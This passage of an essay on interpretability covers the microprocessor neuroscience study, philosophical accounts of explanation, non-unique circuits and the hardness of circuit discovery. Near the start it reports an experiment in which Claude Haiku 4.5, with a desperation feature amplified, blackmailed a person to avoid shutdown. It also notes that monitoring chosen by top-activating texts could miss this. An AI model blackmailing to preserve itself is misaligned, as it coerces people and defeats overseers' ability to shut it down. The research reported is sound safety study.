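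They then tested whether an AI model could pick out the one effective feature in each group of three to five that looked alike. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.355 when also given the words each feature promotes and its connections to later features. The improvement is small, and the test covered only ten groups.

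The same confusion can matter for safety. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested them in an invented scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally refuses, but it blackmailed the person when one of the features was increased, though not when any of the others were. The effective feature's connections suggested that it was about acting on desperation, while the others seemed to be about discussing it. A developer who chose a feature to monitor by reading the texts that activate it most could easily have picked one that didn't lead to blackmail.

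## Would a complete neuron-level model be an explanation?

If researchers had a neuron-level model that matched the real network exactly, down to every connection, they could predict what the network would do and test any change to it, but they might still be unable to explain it. Nobody has such a model of a brain, but engineers have an equivalent one of a microprocessor from the 1970s.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

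*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and video game systems. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors. A simulation based on this map could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and the three games as an animal's behaviours.

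They knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because electrical engineering students learn one. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two of its registers (small stores). The part that adds is made of simple adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

First, they forced each transistor in turn to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, while 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, and none of them specialises in a game, so it would be misleading to call the last group "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors".

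Next, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike, and compared its firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, much as cells in the visual system respond to lines at particular angles. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting the brightness. These transistors' activity probably changed with the stage of the game, as the picture did.

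They also looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent described the whole group badly. Schneidman and colleagues had found the same pattern in the salamander's retina. The pattern in the retina is real, but it reveals little about what a retina computes if a chip with very simple interactions also produces it.

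Methods that describe the whole did only a little better. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence each other got some connections right and missed others. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors with six collective variables. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The researchers could recognise what the variables followed because they had a list of 25 known signals for comparison, which nobody has for a brain.

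None of these results pointed to registers, adders or the cycle of reading and carrying out instructions. The wiring map made a perfect simulation possible, but it didn't reveal this organisation either.

One objection is that a chip is an unfair test, because engineers deliberately separate its hardware from the programs it runs. They make transistors behave as reliable switches so that programmers can ignore them, and the same transistors can run any game. The program that defines Donkey Kong is in the cartridge, so it isn't surprising that nobody could find it in the chip. A brain has no such division, because the connections that do the computing also store much of what the animal has learned. Experiments on one type of neuron at a time can therefore be more informative in a brain. Shiu and colleagues, for example, used such experiments to find neurons that make a fly extend its proboscis.

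Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from chips to brains requires care, but see little reason why the methods should work better on a brain. The chip has only one type of transistor and no randomness, which should make it easier to understand than a brain. This argument is convincing for the brightness and correlation results, because a neuron's activity can also vary with something it has no role in. It is less convincing for the damage experiments, since the three games differ only in their software.

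They also suggest that the effects of damaging the chip would have been easier to interpret if it had been repeating a single operation, and that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. Both suggestions require some idea of what the chip is doing.

### Four views of one memory

Philosophers disagree about what turns a correct model into an explanation. A Hopfield network of 1,000 units that has stored one pattern makes their views easier to compare. The network starts with 200 units that don't match the pattern and ends with all 1,000 matching. A complete simulation would list every unit that switched, in order.

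The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver are the most favourable to a complete neuron-level model. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, they argue that a model explains something, rather than redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly correspond to real parts, activities or forms of organisation in the mechanism, and its equations to real causal relations. According to Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, they also hold that a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant details. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out, Craver denies that more detail is always better and accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy.

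The simulation of the memory network passes this test, because each variable stands for a unit and each weight for a connection. A curve fitted to the number of correct units over time would fail, however well it predicted that number. The overlap m, which measures how well the network's state matches the stored pattern, could pass as a description of how the units are organised. As a model of a brain, the network would do less well on the test, because its connections are symmetric, unlike many in a brain.

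Robert Batterman and Collin Rice think that a model can explain without matching its target in this way. They want to know why very different systems behave alike. Their answer is a demonstration that the details distinguishing these systems don't matter. In the memory network, this takes one line of algebra. If pᵢ is the correct value of unit i, sᵢ is its current value and N is the number of units, the unit receives

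hᵢ = N · m · pᵢ − sᵢ

With 200 units wrong, m is 0.6, so the other units push each unit towards its correct value with a strength of about 600. The unit's own state changes this by only 1. There are more than 10^215 ways to choose the 200 wrong units, and all of them lead to the same memory. A simulation of one starting state would not show this.

Many details of the wiring don't matter either. Cutting a random half of the connections reduces the push to about 300, with random variation of around 20, so practically every unit still moves the right way. Many of the remaining connections then run in only one direction, so Hopfield's energy argument no longer applies, but the network still recovers its memory. This partly answers the complaint about unrealistic connections, because recall in this network doesn't depend on the connections being symmetric.

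Ross argues that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains in this way and can't be made to fit Kaplan and Craver's account. The simple spiking neuron that Montbrió and colleagues used shows how this could work. Cells with different ion channels can all behave like it near their firing thresholds, so its equation describes what they share rather than the channels of any one cell.

Another philosopher, Marc Lange, has raised three objections to Batterman and Rice. *Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that Lange wrongly assumes Batterman and Rice want to relate a special type of model to a particular system. If their account is really about whole classes of systems, it leaves some questions unanswered, such as why a particular network recalled one pattern and not another. Answering that still requires knowing the network's weights. Researchers also have to show that a detail is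 irrelevant before they ignore it. In the four-unit network with two memories, for example, the order in which the units updated determined which memory the network recalled.

Jim Woodward explains an outcome by asking which changes would make a difference to it. If m changes from 0.6 to −0.6, the network ends in the mirror image of the pattern. If different units are wrong but m stays the same, the outcome doesn't change. Once we know m, the states of individual units add nothing to an explanation of where the network ends up, though they do matter for explaining why unit 17 switched when it did. This view is the most useful for the dispute between top-down and bottom-up modelling, because researchers can choose a level by experiment and use different levels for different questions.

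Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's criteria pick explanations at the wrong level, either too low or so high that they are almost empty. For example, one could say that the network recalled the pattern because it started in a state that leads to the pattern. This "cause" explains nothing, even though changing it always changes the outcome and no other detail makes a difference. The overlap is a better explanation because one can calculate it without knowing how the run will end. Woodward's criteria therefore seem to need a further rule about which variables to allow.

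*Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (Chirimuuta, 2014) also responds to Kaplan, and defends explanations that leave out the mechanism. One example is normalisation, which divides a neuron's response by the combined activity of a group of neurons. Neuroscientists use the word for the mathematical operation, whichever cells and chemicals carry it out. Chirimuuta has since argued that scientists simplify because human minds are limited, and that nobody should mistake a useful simplification for a picture of the brain.

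People look for something like m because following all 1,000 units would take more patience than they have. The search succeeds because the outcome depends only on m, which would be true even if nobody were studying the network. Chirimuuta's warning matters more for real brains, where nobody has shown that the details left out make no difference.

### Too large to summarise

Many explanations may be too long for anyone to understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out in AI Frontiers that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The weights are more than a billion times larger. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding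 whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

A short summary must also leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to omit rare cases. They think much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and that the risks are often in those situations. A summary that correctly predicts 99.9% of a model's answers is wrong about 1,000 in a million. If the model helps to plan an attack in ten of those million answers, the summary could miss all ten.

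One reply is that an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to cover all the others. The memory network has 499,500 pairs of connected units, but the 1,000 values in its one stored pattern determine every weight. If it stored 100 random patterns, describing them would take 100,000 values, but explaining how the network recalls a pattern would need only a few more lines, about interference between memories. Similarly, researchers can explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from "Dallas" to "Austin" without describing everything else it knows.

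This reply works well for people who already know which behaviour they want to explain. It is less helpful to a developer worried about a dangerous behaviour that nobody has seen. The developer could store a long explanation on a computer and ask questions about it, so nobody would have to remember all of it. But it might be only one of many explanations that fit the model.

### One network, many explanations

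To explain how a network performs a task, we have to identify the algorithm it uses and the parts that carry it out. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, distinguish two ways to do this. Bottom-up researchers find a circuit and then work out what it computes, while top-down researchers propose an algorithm and then look for parts of the network that match it. They cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, which showed that neither method is certain to find a unique answer, because one algorithm can match many circuits and one circuit can match many algorithms.

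The earlier network, which responds when exactly one of two inputs is on, shows how this can happen. Suppose it has two identical "either" units and two identical "both" units. The output unit adds 1 for each active "either" unit, subtracts 2 for each active "both" unit, and fires if the total is positive. One unit of each kind is enough to give the right answer in every case. There are four such pairs, so a researcher looking for the smallest circuit would find four. Adding one or both of the spare units to a pair still gives a working circuit, so there are nine in all.

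Each circuit also fits more than one algorithm. The network may check whether either input is on and then rule out the case where both are. Or it may count the inputs that are on, with one kind of unit active when the count is at least one and the other when it is two, and respond if the count is exactly one. Both descriptions correctly predict what every unit does in all four cases.

In the lobster, many circuits produced one behaviour, whereas here one network with known weights has several explanations.

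Choosing between circuits has practical consequences, though the choice between algorithms may be harmless if they differ only in wording. A researcher who chose the first "either" unit and the first "both" unit might expect the network to fail without the first "either" unit, but the second would take over. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this kind of ambiguity the Rashomon effect and considers it perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits, because different methods can produce different circuits for the same behaviour.

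One remedy is to look for a group of units that includes at least one from every working circuit. In the example, the two "either" units form such a group, so removing both always breaks the behaviour. But finding such a group in a large network is very hard, even when every weight is known.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved how hard several such searches are in networks like the MLP blocks of language models. One problem, finding a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same answer as the whole network for a particular input, is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed circuit, but nobody knows a method that can quickly find one in every network. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder.

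There are about 10⁴⁰⁸ ways to choose 100 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. That number alone doesn't make the problem hard, because a computer can sort a long list without trying every order. But the proof shows that a similar shortcut for finding circuits in all networks would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known shortcut. The problem stays hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

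Some related problems are easy. A computer can efficiently find every neuron that responds strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, such as texts that do and don't mention the Titanic. It can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which works by itself and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. If neurons are removed from a network one by one in a fixed order, the network works at the start and fails by the end, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. By repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range, a computer can find such a point among 459,000 neurons in about 19 tests. The circuit just before that point is quasi-minimal, although it may contain thousands of unnecessary neurons.

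Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some of the mixed results in research on circuits. A well-known automatic method tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal has little effect. It is fast, so it probably can't solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits may include unnecessary parts and may not match the model on untested inputs.

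These proofs are about the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Researchers can also translate the single-input version of the problem into a standard logic problem, for which good software exists. And they may not need the smallest circuit. Arora and colleagues found about 100 neurons that were enough to control a model's choice of verb, which is useful even if a smaller set would also work.

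A complete model of a brain would not avoid the problem. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves a similar result for understanding brain circuits. Even if researchers overcame every experimental obstacle, the computation would still be hard, and an approximate answer would be no easier to guarantee.

### Comparing explanations without stating them

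Sun and Toneva propose to avoid part of the problem by asking whether two networks work the same way, without first specifying how they work. They start with a circuit that other researchers have found in each network, then change parts outside it to make a variant that should still use the same algorithm. They compare a network's internal activity with that of its own variant and that of the other network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time.

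They score this as

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of times a network's own variant was the closer match. Each round includes one comparison for each network. In 100 rounds, a network's own variant might be closer in 110 of the 200 comparisons, for a congruity of 0.9. If it were closer in all 200, the congruity would be 0.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

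They then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that the GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and the Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. The Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights appeared to work the same way, so researchers could study the smaller one and apply the explanation to the larger.

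This could save a lot of work, but the method still needs a circuit to start from. If several circuits fit, the choice between them determines which parts Sun and Toneva can change. Two networks can also use the same algorithm without anybody knowing what it is, so the method can only extend an existing explanation to another network.

### Working from both ends

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that researchers should work at several levels at once and use what they learn at each to correct the others. They add a fourth level to Marr's three, for the basic operations from which an algorithm is built. They argue that bottom-up research needs theories, because researchers always choose which parts to examine, which behaviours to test and how to interpret the results. Top-down research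 is also limited, because a different mechanism might have produced the same results.

Their example is how a language model recalls facts. At the top level, the task is to take a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", and supply the missing answer, Paris. One possible algorithm raises the scores of words associated with each and picks the word with the highest total. If "France" adds 3 points each to "Paris" and "euro", and "capital" adds 2 each to "Paris" and "Rome", then "Paris" has the highest total, with 5.

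The next level describes an operation that could raise the scores. Vilas and colleagues suggest a key-value memory, in which a key detects something in the input and a matching value adds the associated information. At the lowest level, a neuron in an MLP block could do this, with its incoming weights as the key and its output vector as the value. If so, some neurons should respond strongly to "France", and their output vectors should make words related to France more likely. If researchers find no such neurons, they have to revise the proposed operation or the algorithm.

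Finding where a model stores a fact is not enough to explain its behaviour. Vilas and colleagues cite research on GPT models showing that locating factual information in the middle layers didn't reliably show where to edit it. They think a step-by-step account of how the model produces its answer might have led to better predictions. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but they understood the role of each part better once they had a theory of the steps that speech processing requires.

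Vilas and colleagues' proposal should reduce the number of explanations that fit, because each has to agree with evidence from several levels, but it can't guarantee that only one will remain. They mostly support it with examples from neuroscience and a sketch of factual recall, so it is more a sensible research plan than a proven method. They also want researchers to check whether a method would reveal that a proposed mechanism is wrong, for example by trying it on a system whose design is already known, such as Jonas and Kording's microprocessor.
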